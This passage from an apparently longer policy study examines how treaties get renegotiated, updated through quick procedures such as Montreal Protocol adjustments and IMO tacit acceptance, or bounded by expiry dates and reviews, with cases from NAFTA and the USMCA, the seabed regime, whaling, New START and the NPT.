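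Some treaties let a large majority bind every party to an amendment, which avoids a split between states that ratify it and states that don't. An amendment to the United Nations Charter binds all members once two thirds of them, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, have ratified it. States are wary of such rules where they have a lot to lose. The modernised Energy Charter Treaty follows the usual rule and binds only the states that ratify it.

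### Does being sued lead governments to renegotiate?

The best statistical evidence on renegotiation comes from bilateral investment treaties. The political scientists Yoram Haftel and Alexander Thompson followed 2,043 of them from 1962 to 2010 and found 177 renegotiations. About 60% of these produced a new treaty, and the rest added a protocol to the old one. In an average year, governments renegotiated only about 0.6% of the treaties in force.

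Haftel and Thompson tested whether governments renegotiate treaties after investors sue them. Their main model estimates how the risk of renegotiation in a given year, for a treaty that has lasted until then, varies with the number of new claims against its two parties. If neither party had faced a claim, the model predicts that about 15% of treaties would be renegotiated within 30 years. If the two had faced at least three claims between them in the previous three years, it predicts about 25%. More claims worldwide did not make renegotiation more likely, which fits Poulsen and Aisbett's finding that governments learned from their own cases and not from their neighbours'.

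The predicted share was also higher for treaties with a country that had recently joined the EU (28%, compared with 16% for the rest), because new members had to bring their treaties into line with EU law. Older treaties were more likely to change, as were those where a government of a different political leaning had taken office. Changes in investment flows made no measurable difference.

Broude, Haftel and Thompson (2021), in *Legitimation Through Renegotiation*, compared the old and new texts of 161 renegotiated agreements and found that most left the arbitration provisions unchanged or made them friendlier to investors. Germany and China, for instance, added strong arbitration clauses to old treaties that lacked them, since both had companies abroad to protect. Only the more recent agreements tended to limit investors' protections and give governments back some room to regulate.

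A companion study, *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (Thompson, Broude and Haftel, 2019), found a different pattern among governments that investors had sued. It scored how tightly treaty provisions restrict regulation and examined how governments had changed their commitments, in a period when about 300 agreements had been renegotiated or terminated. Exposure to claims led governments either to renegotiate for more freedom to regulate or to end the treaty, though the effect varied with the provision and with how the state was involved. The two results are compatible if sued governments wanted more freedom but many of the other renegotiations had different purposes.

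This evidence does not prove that claims cause renegotiation, because an economic crisis or a new government may produce both the measures that investors challenge and the wish for a new treaty. Haftel and Thompson measured claims a year or more before the renegotiation, which helps establish the order of events but does not rule out a common cause. They also combined the claims against both parties, so their result does not show which government asked for the change.

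The larger gap is that the data include only completed renegotiations, not refused requests. A low renegotiation rate could therefore mean that few governments asked or that many asked and failed. All the treaties in the Haftel and Thompson data are also bilateral, so the results offer little evidence about how dozens of governments could agree.

### Rewriting the seabed rules before they took effect

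The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea covers nearly everything states do at sea, from shipping to fishing. Part XI declared minerals on the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction to be the "common heritage of mankind". It created an International Seabed Authority to license mining and share the proceeds, and a company called the Enterprise to mine on the Authority's behalf.

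The United States accepted most of the convention but refused to sign because of Part XI, and most other industrialised countries signed without ratifying. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified, almost all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). Sixty were enough to bring the convention into force on 16 November 1994. The Authority would then have started work without the countries that had the money and technology to mine.

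The bargain had also lost much of its value. In the 1970s, negotiators expected seabed mining to start soon. By 1990, private investment had virtually stopped, and commercial mining looked unlikely before the next century. Many governments had moved towards market economics, which made production quotas and a state-funded mining company less attractive. Developing countries were therefore being asked to give up income they now expected to be decades away.

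The UN Secretary-General began informal talks with about 30 states in July 1990 and opened them to all in 1992. Documents in the International Seabed Authority's *Secretary-General's Informal Consultations on Outstanding Issues Relating to the Deep Seabed Mining* (2002) show that the legal form of the deal was a problem in itself. A note of April 1993 considered four options:

- **A protocol amending the convention.** This would clearly bind states, but the talks had no mandate to renegotiate Part XI, and governments that had ratified would have to go back on their ratifications. It might also take years to enter into force.
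- **An agreement on interpretation.** This would be simpler, but some of the changes, particularly to voting, were plainly amendments.
- **A temporary arrangement.** A small Authority would start work, and a conference would write the mining rules once mining became feasible.
- **An additional agreement.** It would enter into force with the convention and leave the Authority to settle the remaining questions.

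Delegates agreed that the result had to be legally binding, must not create two regimes, and should respect the position of states that had already ratified. In August 1993 a group from eleven developed and developing countries circulated an anonymous draft of an "implementation" agreement, and the draft became the basis for the final text.

The name was tactful, because the agreement did far more than implement Part XI. As the text in the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994) provides, the agreement and Part XI form a single instrument, and the agreement prevails wherever they conflict. Its annex then lists provisions of the convention that "shall not apply". Oxman (1994), in *The 1994 Agreement and the Convention*, matches the changes to the American objections of 1982. The main ones were:

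- Limits on seabed production disappeared, and trade rules on subsidies took their place.
- Mining companies no longer had to hand over technology to the Enterprise or to developing countries.
- Governments no longer had to pay for the Enterprise's first mine, and it had to start through joint ventures.
- Groups of states with particular interests gained a veto in the Authority's 36-member council. In a group of four, three states could block most decisions of substance.
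- A future review conference lost its power to impose amendments on states that had not accepted them.

Timing made renegotiation easier legally as well as politically. The convention had its own amendment procedures, but according to the 1993 note, these did not bind states until the convention entered into force. Governments therefore had until it did so in November 1994 to change it by ordinary agreement. The General Assembly adopted the new text on 28 July by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions. Russia abstained because it thought the rules on early investors favoured the United States.

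The drafters still had to bring in the states that had ratified the old text, and they did it by making acceptance easy:

1. Any state that ratified the convention after 28 July 1994 automatically accepted the agreement too.
2. A state that had already ratified could sign under a simplified procedure. The agreement would then bind it after twelve months unless it objected in writing.
3. States that had supported the agreement's adoption applied it provisionally from 16 November 1994 unless they opted out.

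The agreement entered fully into force on 28 July 1996. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the implementation of Part XI* lists 151 parties, while the convention has about 170. The remaining states ratified the convention before the 1994 change and never accepted it. The old Part XI still formally binds them, but they take part in an Authority that works under the new rules, so no separate institution runs the second regime that delegates feared.

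Germany, Britain, Japan and most other industrialised countries joined. American objections had shaped the text, and the drafters had in effect reserved a council seat for the United States, but the Senate never approved the text, so the United States did not join. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, outside the Authority.

### Replacing NAFTA under threat

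NAFTA allowed any party to leave on six months' notice. President Trump threatened to leave in 2017, and talks on a replacement began that August. The United States reached a deal with Mexico a year later and told Canada to join or be left out. Canada joined on 30 September 2018, and the three leaders signed the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) that November. The USMCA replaced NAFTA on 1 July 2020, after further changes that Democrats in Congress demanded. All three countries ratified it, so none was left with the old text.

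While the talks were going on, American Affairs, a policy journal, complained that a rethink of investor-state arbitration seemed to be missing from the administration's priorities. In the end, few parts of NAFTA changed more:

| Investors and host state | Under NAFTA | Under the USMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Between the United States and Canada | Arbitration over all the main protections, with no need to try local courts first | No arbitration |
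| Between Canada and Mexico | The same | None under the USMCA, but investors can use a Pacific trade agreement to which both countries belong |
| Between the United States and Mexico | The same | Arbitration over discrimination and outright expropriation only, after a final local ruling or 30 months in local courts |
| Holders of certain government contracts, between the United States and Mexico | The same | Wider protections and no need to try local courts, in sectors such as oil, gas, power and telecommunications |

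The promise of fair and equitable treatment, the subject of the 2001 note, is still in the treaty. But the governments largely removed the problem of how tribunals interpret it by ending most investors' right to enforce it themselves before a tribunal.

For three years after NAFTA ended, investors could still bring claims under its terms over investments they already held. TC Energy, a Canadian company, used this window to seek more than $15 billion after President Biden cancelled the permit for its Keystone XL pipeline in January 2021. In 2024 a majority of the tribunal dismissed the claim, holding that the window did not cover measures that governments took after NAFTA ended.

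The threat of withdrawal was serious, since Canada and Mexico each sent around three quarters of their exports to the United States. It probably helped Washington get stricter rules on cars and more access to Canada's dairy market, but it explains less about what happened to arbitration. Canada had lost several arbitration cases, and its foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, welcomed the end of a system that she said had cost taxpayers more than C$300 million. The American negotiators thought arbitration encouraged companies to move production abroad. Mexico wanted to reassure foreign investors, and American energy companies lobbied to keep their protection there, which is roughly where arbitration survived.

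### Which conditions matter?

Having few parties helps, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. NAFTA had only three parties, but well over a hundred governments accepted the seabed agreement. A small group drafted that agreement, and its consent rules meant that not all governments that had signed had to ratify again. Most bilateral investment treaties have never been renegotiated, although each has only two parties. Gordon and Pohl also found that these treaties were rarely replaced.

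A credible alternative matters more, provided it makes the old terms less valuable to the parties that like them. Without a deal, developing countries would have had a Seabed Authority with little money and few miners. Canada and Mexico risked losing their preferential access to the American market, and NAFTA had no survival clause to keep protecting existing investments after it ended. India's investment treaties had such clauses, so its partners could wait.

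In both successful cases, most parties also wanted the change or had little left to lose from it. But in the WTO talks on zeroing, many members still benefited from the ban. A threat may overcome such opposition, but the NAFTA arbitration rules are weak evidence that it can, since two of the three governments already wanted to cut arbitration back.

Side payments helped win over those who stood to lose. The seabed agreement kept the common heritage principle, which one delegate in the UN General Assembly (1994) debate singled out for praise. It also promised aid to developing countries whose mines might suffer from competition with seabed mining, and the UN budget covered the Authority's first costs. The NAFTA governments gave existing investors three more years and let some energy companies keep most of their protection.

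The seabed negotiators made one serious mistake with their concessions to the United States. The agreement could enter into force only if at least five developed countries with early mining investments accepted it, but the United States did not have to be one of them. The new terms therefore took effect without the Senate's approval, and developing countries had no concessions left to withhold.

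## Can a treaty update its technical terms without being renegotiated?

Even a successful renegotiation takes years, and a treaty whose limits depend on science or technology may need new figures sooner. Drafters of such treaties usually put the aims and basic duties in the main text, which states can change only by ratifying an amendment. They put most of the figures, lists and dates in an annex or schedule that the parties can revise more quickly. A state accepts this quicker procedure when it ratifies the treaty, so later changes can bind it without another vote in its parliament.

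The rules vary in how many states must agree and in whether a state that disagrees can stay out:

| Treaty | What the parties can change quickly | Votes needed | Can one state opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol (ozone layer) | Limits and dates for chemicals it already covers | Consensus if possible, otherwise two thirds of the parties voting, including a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest | No |
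| SOLAS (safety of ships) | Most technical annexes | Two thirds of those voting, but the change fails if more than a third of the parties, or parties with half the world's tonnage, object | Yes, by objecting |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Lists of chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection | A 41-member council recommends the change. If any party objects within 90 days, all the parties decide, by two thirds if consensus fails | No |
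| Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs | Lists of controlled drugs | A simple majority of a 53-member UN commission | No, but any party can appeal to another UN body |
| Whaling convention | Catch limits, seasons, protected species and areas | Three fourths of the members voting | Yes, by objecting |

### How the Montreal Protocol got rid of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans until scientists found that they destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits how much of these and similar chemicals each country may produce and consume. As signed, it required industrialised countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs, and a large enough majority could have cancelled even that cut.

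When negotiators agreed on this, nobody had yet established what was causing the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Within months, new measurements tied it to chlorine from CFCs, and the parties then tightened the schedule twice:

| Decision | CFC consumption allowed in industrialised countries, as a share of the 1986 level |
|---|---|
| Montreal, September 1987 | 100% from mid-1989, 80% from mid-1993, 50% from mid-1998 |
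| London, June 1990 | 50% from 1995, 15% from 1997, zero from 2000 |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | 25% from 1994, zero from 1996 |

The Montreal Protocol originally required countries to halve their CFC use. Seven years after taking effect, it had banned CFCs in rich countries except for essential uses such as asthma inhalers. The limit for developing countries with low consumption fell to zero later, in 2010.

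Both changes were adjustments, which Article 2(9) allows for chemicals that the treaty already covers. The secretariat must circulate a party's proposal six months before the meeting. An adopted adjustment normally binds all parties six months after the official notification. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the London limits took effect on 7 March 1991, about eight months after the meeting. An adjustment can be as small as a single figure. *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* shows that in 1995 the parties changed "three point one" to "two point eight" in the formula that caps HCFCs, a less harmful substitute for CFCs.

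Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The London meeting tightened the CFC limits by adjustment and added other chemicals, including the solvent carbon tetrachloride, by an amendment that took effect only in August 1992. In 2016 the parties adopted an amendment in Kigali that added HFCs, which do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. The United States did not ratify that amendment until 2022. The slower procedure was appropriate because governments that had joined a treaty to protect the ozone layer were taking on duties to protect the climate.

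The voting rule has also changed. Originally, the two thirds who voted for an adjustment also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave a few large users a veto. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* (1990) replaced that requirement with a double majority, which requires majorities of both developing and industrialised countries within the two thirds. If all 198 of today's parties voted, developing countries could supply all 132 votes needed for two thirds, but an adjustment would still need a majority of the industrialised countries. The amendment also gave developing countries a collective veto and created a fund to pay their extra costs.

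The parties have so far adopted every adjustment by consensus. The voting rule may still matter, since a government that expects to lose a vote has less reason to hold out, but nobody can measure that effect.

The parties must base adjustments on assessments they carry out at least every four years with the help of expert panels. One panel studies the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and a third technology and costs. The technology panel probably did most to speed up the phase-out, because it could tell governments which uses already had a substitute. Many of its experts have worked for companies that make or use the chemicals, so they know the subject well but may have a commercial interest in the panel's findings.

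The Montreal Protocol had unusually favourable conditions. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and some of them expected to profit from the substitutes. Quick updating let governments act on an agreement they were already reaching, so the case is weaker evidence of what happens when they disagree.

### Tacit acceptance

Shipping conventions now use a different method. Amendments to the conventions of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, used to take effect only after two thirds of a convention's parties had accepted them. Most governments did not object to the amendments but never got round to accepting them. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none of the amendments adopted between 1966 and 1973 to SOLAS, the main convention on ship safety, received enough acceptances.

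The 1974 version of SOLAS introduced tacit acceptance, under which a change takes effect on a set date unless enough governments object. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months. A routine example is the *Amendments to the Appendix to Annex V* of MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships. No government objected by the deadline of 1 February 2005, so the amendments took effect that August.

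Suppose a convention has 120 parties. Under tacit acceptance with a one-third threshold, 40 governments must object to stop a change. If two thirds must accept it explicitly, 41 governments can stop it by not replying. The number of governments needed to block the change is almost the same, but tacit acceptance counts silence as support.

This difference became central to a dispute over climate policy. In April 2025 IMO members approved in principle a Net-Zero Framework, which would limit emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limit. The plan was to add it to MARPOL's annex on air pollution by tacit acceptance. When members met to adopt it that October, several governments asked for explicit acceptance instead. CIMAC's *Extraordinary IMO MEPC meeting fails to adopt Net-Zero Framework* (2025) reports that this would have required two thirds of the parties, representing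 at least half of the world's tonnage, to accept the change. Members voted 57 to 49 for a Saudi motion to adjourn for a year. In February 2026 an American official warned that the IMO's future was at risk if it took such decisions without explicit acceptance, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026).

On 4 December 2026 members postponed adoption again, to October 2027, according to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*. They will also consider a weaker text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that this text leaves the new emission targets open and would let shipping companies invest in green projects, possibly at a profit, instead of paying into a fund.

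The opponents reasonably argue that a worldwide charge on ships is more than a technical detail and that parliaments might expect a say. Supporters can reply that every party to MARPOL agreed to tacit acceptance when it joined, and that members used it in 2011 to impose energy efficiency standards on new ships. *Article 16 Amendments*, the MARPOL provision on changes, also lets a party declare that an amendment to an annex will not bind it without its express approval. This protects the government's legal freedom, but its shipowners may still have to comply because other countries can enforce the new rules against foreign ships in their ports.

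### New nerve agents on the chemical weapons list

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. Its three schedules identify the chemicals that governments must declare and let inspectors check.

In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Novichoks were not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, so that October the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of them. Russia responded with its own proposal. On 27 November 2019 the parties adopted the Western proposal and a shortened version of the Russian one by consensus, and the additions took effect on 7 June 2020. They were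 the first changes to the schedules since states signed the convention.

Hostile governments could agree on the new entries partly because the stakes were low. The treaty's main text had already settled the divisive question of what counts as a chemical weapon, so using a Novichok as one was illegal before the change. Russia could also accept the entries without admitting anything about Salisbury.

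### Why the drug conventions adapt slowly

The UN drug conventions of 1961, 1971 and 1988 also have lists of substances that governments revise regularly, but these revisions cannot change the basic rule that people may use the listed drugs only for medical and scientific purposes. In December 2020, on the World Health Organization's advice, the UN's drug commission voted 27 to 25 to remove cannabis from the strictest list. Cannabis stayed on another list, so the ban on recreational sales remained.

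Changing the basic rule takes an amendment, and the procedure in the 1961 convention resembles tacit acceptance. A proposal takes effect if no party rejects it within 18 months. If even one does, the UN's Economic and Social Council may drop it or call a conference. Bewley-Taylor and Fitzmaurice (2018), in *The Evolution and Modernisation of Treaty Regimes*, describe Bolivia's 2009 attempt to delete the ban on chewing coca leaf, a traditional practice that its new constitution protected. Seventeen states, led by the United States, objected, and the amendment failed.

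Bolivia then left the convention and rejoined with a reservation, a statement that a provision does not apply to the state making it. Blocking the reservation required objections from a third of the parties, or 62 states. Only 15 objected, and Bolivia's membership resumed on 10 February 2013. A similar request by Bolivia had failed earlier, when one objection was enough to block it, but that request would have changed the rule for every party rather than for Bolivia alone.

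Other governments have acted without waiting for the conventions to permit it. Uruguay, Canada and several American states legalised recreational cannabis, and Canada openly admitted that doing so would breach the conventions. Bewley-Taylor and Fitzmaurice argue that outdated procedures may partly explain why the regime is so rigid. UN bodies with limited membership make its decisions, whereas environmental treaties hold regular conferences of all their parties. But many governments still support prohibition, and a conference of all the parties would probably split over cannabis too. Because the text is rigid, the formal rule has stayed the same while practice has moved away from it, which is also a form of drift.

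### How a power to set catch limits became a ban

The whaling regime shows that easy updating can also cause drift. Fifteen governments, most of them with whaling industries, signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946). It created the International Whaling Commission, which gives each member one vote and can change the convention's schedule of detailed rules.

Article V lists what the schedule may cover, including protected species, closed waters and the maximum catch in a season. Changes must be necessary to carry out the convention's aims, be based on scientific findings, and take into account the interests of the whaling industry and of consumers of whale products. A change binds all members after 90 days unless a government objects. If one does, the others have at least another 90 days to object, and the change then binds only those that have not objected.

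For its first two decades, the International Whaling Commission let whalers take so many whales that several species came close to extinction. Public opinion then turned against whaling in many countries. The commission grew from fewer than 20 members in the mid-1970s to nearly 40 by 1982, and most of the new members did not hunt whales commercially. In July 1982 the commission set all commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985–86 season. The vote was 25 to 7, with five abstentions, just above the three fourths required. The commission also promised a review by 1990, but the moratorium is still in force.

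Governments that support whaling see this as a clear case of drift. The 1946 preamble gives the purpose as conserving whales to "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry", and they argue that an indefinite ban leaves no industry to develop. They add that the commission's scientific committee had not recommended a ban covering every species, and that states with no stake in whaling outvoted those with one.

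Opponents of whaling cite the same preamble, which opens with the interest of all nations in protecting whales for future generations. Countries that do not hunt whales can also join the convention. It lets the commission set a maximum catch and does not prohibit setting it at zero. Opponents argue that after decades of overhunting, uncertainty about how many whales were left was itself a scientific reason to stop.

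In 2014, the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's whaling programme in the Antarctic did not qualify for the convention's exemption for scientific research. It held that the convention aims both to conserve whales and to allow their sustainable exploitation, and that changes to the schedule may emphasise one aim over the other but cannot alter the convention's purpose. The Court did not have to decide whether the moratorium exceeded that limit.

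A temporary halt while scientists counted whales is easy to defend under the treaty's text, but a 40-year ban on hunting even abundant species is harder to reconcile with the duty to consider the industry. The drift therefore came more from what happened after the 1982 vote than from the vote itself. In the early 1990s the scientific committee produced a cautious formula for safe catch limits. The commission accepted it in 1994 but has never used it, because members could not agree on how to supervise the hunt and many opposed whaling on principle. Ending the moratorium also requires three fourths of the votes, so when the commission had 89 members in 2018, 23 of them were enough to keep it.

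Members that wanted to continue whaling took different routes:

- **Norway** objected in time and has never been bound by the moratorium. It resumed commercial whaling in 1993.
- **Iceland** did not object. It left in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation, as Bolivia later did with the drug convention.
- **Japan** objected but withdrew its objection in the 1980s, after the United States threatened its access to American fishing grounds. It then hunted under the research exemption.

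In September 2018 Japan proposed that the International Whaling Commission set new catch limits for abundant whale species and lower the voting threshold for some decisions. The commission rejected the proposal by 41 votes to 27. Japan announced that December that it would leave, withdrew on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day. It now hunts only in its own waters and has stopped going to the Antarctic, so opponents of whaling also gained something from its departure.

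### Which safeguards matter

A high voting threshold protects states less than it seems to if the membership can change. Three fourths was a demanding standard in 1946, but it did not protect whaling countries once most members were not whalers. A double majority protects better because it also gives the most affected states a vote as a group. If the whaling convention had required a majority of whaling members, the moratorium would probably have failed. But a group of states with a veto can also block badly needed changes, and whaling countries had a poor record of restraining themselves.

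Scientific advice helps when governments share a goal and need to know how to reach it. Both the ozone and whaling treaties require a scientific basis for changes, with very different results. The ozone panels could show governments how soon to stop using a chemical they had agreed to give up. Whale scientists could calculate a safe catch, but they could not settle whether people should hunt whales.

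A right to object lets a government that loses a vote stay in the regime without being bound by the result. Objections did limited harm in whaling, where few countries wanted to hunt, but they would have weakened the ozone treaty, since one large producer outside the limits could have supplied everyone else. The right also only helps a government that can still use it. Japan withdrew its objection to the whaling ban and could not renew it, so it had to choose between accepting the ban and leaving.

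The most useful safeguard is probably a limit on what the quick procedure may change. Under the ozone treaty, a vote can tighten the limit on a listed chemical, but adding a new chemical requires ratification. Drafters could similarly let a vote move a numerical limit only within a stated range. This would suit a limit on the computation used to train an AI system (a compute cap), which Finke envisages raising in steps. A badly chosen range can do harm, however. A minimum catch in the whaling convention would have ruled out the moratorium, but it could also have ruled out the complete protection that the commission gave blue whales in the 1960s.

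## Do expiry dates and scheduled reviews keep early terms from becoming permanent?

The quick procedures in the ozone and shipping treaties help only when enough governments want a change. If most are content or busy, the old terms stay. Drafters can instead set a date on which the parties must decide whether to keep the treaty, or must at least meet to review it.

### Why states limit a treaty's life

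End dates are common in treaties. In *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos reports on 234 agreements drawn at random from the United Nations' treaty register. More than 80% of the economic agreements and just over half of the environmental ones had an end date. About half of security treaties also have one, with an average term of five years, according to her figures cited in Onderco's *Networked Nonproliferation*.

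Koremenos (2019) argues in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* that a limited term can make a promise more reliable. States often can't tell at the outset who will gain most from a treaty, because prices, technology or politics may change. She found that this uncertainty was high for 60% of the agreements in her sample. A government that fears being stuck with a bad bargain may refuse to sign a permanent treaty, or may insist on terms so vague that they require little.

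In a made-up example, two states can sign a treaty worth 10 a year to them in total. They know one will gain 12 a year and the other will lose 2, but not which. They can sign for 20 years, or for five years and then renegotiate, at a cost of 5 each, to share the gains equally.

| Total for one state over 20 years | If it is the lucky one | If it is the unlucky one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms for 20 years | 240 | −40 | 100 |
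| Renegotiation after five years | 130 | 60 | 95 |

Renegotiation leaves each state 5 worse off on average but removes the risk of losing 40. Renegotiation becomes more attractive as uncertainty grows and as governments become more cautious, and less attractive as talks become more expensive. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) derived these three predictions from a formal model, and its data supported them. The example assumes that the treaty ends unless the states renegotiate, so the lucky state accepts an equal split because it would otherwise have nothing. If the old terms continued instead, it could refuse to talk and keep its 12.

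The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 gave each exporting country a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with fast-growing harvests wanted room to expand. Koremenos argues that they could agree only because the deal was temporary. Later agreements changed the quotas three times, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8% by 1983.

End dates also seem to make agreement easier. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an end date took twice as long to negotiate. Some of that gap may be because governments bargain harder over subjects where they want permanent rules. Both this study and Koremenos's data leave out negotiations that failed, so they can't show directly how often an end date kept a negotiation from failing.

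### Four default outcomes

| What happens if the parties can't agree | Case | Who benefits from deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty ends | New START | A party that wants to be free of the limits |
| The treaty continues until a party gives notice | Washington Naval Treaty | Parties that like the terms, until one of the others gives notice |
| The treaty continues and the parties keep reviewing it | Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1995 | Parties that like the terms |
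| Interim terms continue until permanent ones take effect | Intelsat, 1964 to 1973 | The party that does best under the interim terms |

### New START runs out

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It had a ten-year term, and the two governments could extend it once, by up to five years. In February 2021, two days before it would have ended, they extended it to 5 February 2026. To keep binding limits after that date, they needed a new agreement.

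By then only the numerical limits were still working. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits. President Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin's spokesman dismissed a reported plan to observe the limits informally for at least six months and said any extension would have to be formal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026).

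Informal observance had worked after a five-year agreement on long-range missiles expired in 1977, when Washington and Moscow each announced that they would keep to it while they negotiated a successor. This time nothing replaced the treaty. In August, a source told Kommersant that the two countries were holding no talks on the subject and that Russia saw no point in making new proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). Blinova's *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. This statement of principle does not limit any country's arsenal.

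According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, argued that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer made sense. He pointed to China's build-up and Russia's short-range nuclear weapons. Expiry freed the United States from limits it considered outdated, but it also freed Russia, and China had still not accepted any limits.

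### One notice ends the naval treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Japan was allowed only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Under Article XXIII, the treaty would last until 31 December 1936 and then continue, unless one of the five gave two years' notice, which would end it for all of them.

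Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934 because it wanted naval equality, and the Washington Naval Treaty ended on the last day of 1936. (Finke dates the notice to the end of a 24-year period, but Japan gave it less than 13 years after signing.) The treaty also required the five parties to hold a conference after any notice. They met in London in December 1935, but Japan walked out the next month when the others refused it equality. The requirement led the parties to renegotiate on schedule but could not guarantee an agreement.

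### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The United States and the Soviet Union wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to last indefinitely. Italy, West Germany and Switzerland objected in 1967 that nobody could predict how nuclear technology would develop. Onderco recounts that Italy's delegate warned against locking future generations into "an iron corset". The compromise, Article X.2, required a conference after 25 years to decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

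The article did not specify what would happen if no option won a majority. Some developing countries argued that the treaty would then expire automatically in 1995. Thomas Graham, the diplomat who led the US campaign for a permanent treaty, rejected this reading in *The Duration of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*.

By then the Europeans had dropped their objections. The opposition came from members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 110 mostly developing countries, who thought the five recognised nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Selezneva (2025), in *Russian-American Cooperation on NPT Extension*, describes several alternatives they considered:

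- **A single extension.** Nigeria suggested 10 to 15 years.
- **Renewal by vote.** South Africa proposed a series of fixed periods, each of which would begin only if the parties voted for it.
- **Continuation unless the parties voted to stop.** Mexico floated another conference after 25 years that could decide to end the treaty.

Early surveys found about 80 governments in favour of indefinite extension and another 15 or 16 leaning that way, barely a majority. Graham visited more than 50 countries to win votes. American officials feared that a narrow win would leave the treaty with too little authority, so they had reason to offer something in return.

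*The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) sets out the terms of the deal, which came from South Africa and Indonesia. The treaty would become permanent. In return, the parties would hold a review conference every five years, with preparatory meetings in between, and adopt disarmament goals. These included a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, talks on a ban on producing material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals. A separate resolution called for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. According to UNIDIR's *1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopts resolution Middle East*, Arab states regard this resolution as the reason they agreed. The conference adopted the package without a vote, recording only that a majority supported indefinite extension.

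The two halves of the bargain were not equally binding. According to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), Graham told reporters that the extension was legally binding and the other decisions only politically binding, while Indonesia insisted that all three were equally important. Governments completed the test ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. Talks on weapons material have not started, and the Middle East still has no nuclear-free zone. The American and Russian arsenals shrank a great deal, but mostly under separate agreements that have since lapsed.

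When parties extended the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995, non-nuclear states gave up a future vote on renewal in which they would have had an overwhelming majority. If they had won a series of 25-year terms on South Africa's model, the treaty would have ended in 2020 unless most parties chose to renew it. Today they can criticise the nuclear powers at a review conference, but the treaty continues whatever happens there. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document.

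The leverage they lost is easy to overestimate, though. *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, argues that most states value the treaty chiefly because it stops their neighbours from getting the bomb. A threat to let the treaty end would have been hard to believe, since its end would have harmed the countries making the threat. A threat to renew it for only five years would have been more credible, and that is probably the most useful leverage they gave up.

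### North America's sixteen-year clock

During the NAFTA renegotiation, the United States first demanded that the new agreement expire every five years unless all three governments renewed it. Canada and Mexico objected, and Article 34.7 of the USMCA was the compromise. It gives the agreement a 16-year term, to 1 July 2036, and requires a joint review after six years. If all three governments confirm at the review that they want to continue the agreement, a new 16-year term begins. If any of them declines, they must hold a review every year, and they can still agree to an extension at any time before the agreement ends.

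On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend its trade agreement with Canada and Mexico. Its trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that Washington would keep working on "the agreement's shortcomings and our trade deficits", according to CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026). The agreement remains in force, but it will now end in 2036 instead of 2042 unless the three governments agree otherwise.

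So far the clause has served more to apply pressure than to correct the agreement. The July review did not change the text. The agreement never committed its parties to balanced trade, so Greer's mention of trade deficits also suggests that Washington wants better terms rather than a return to those it signed in 2018.

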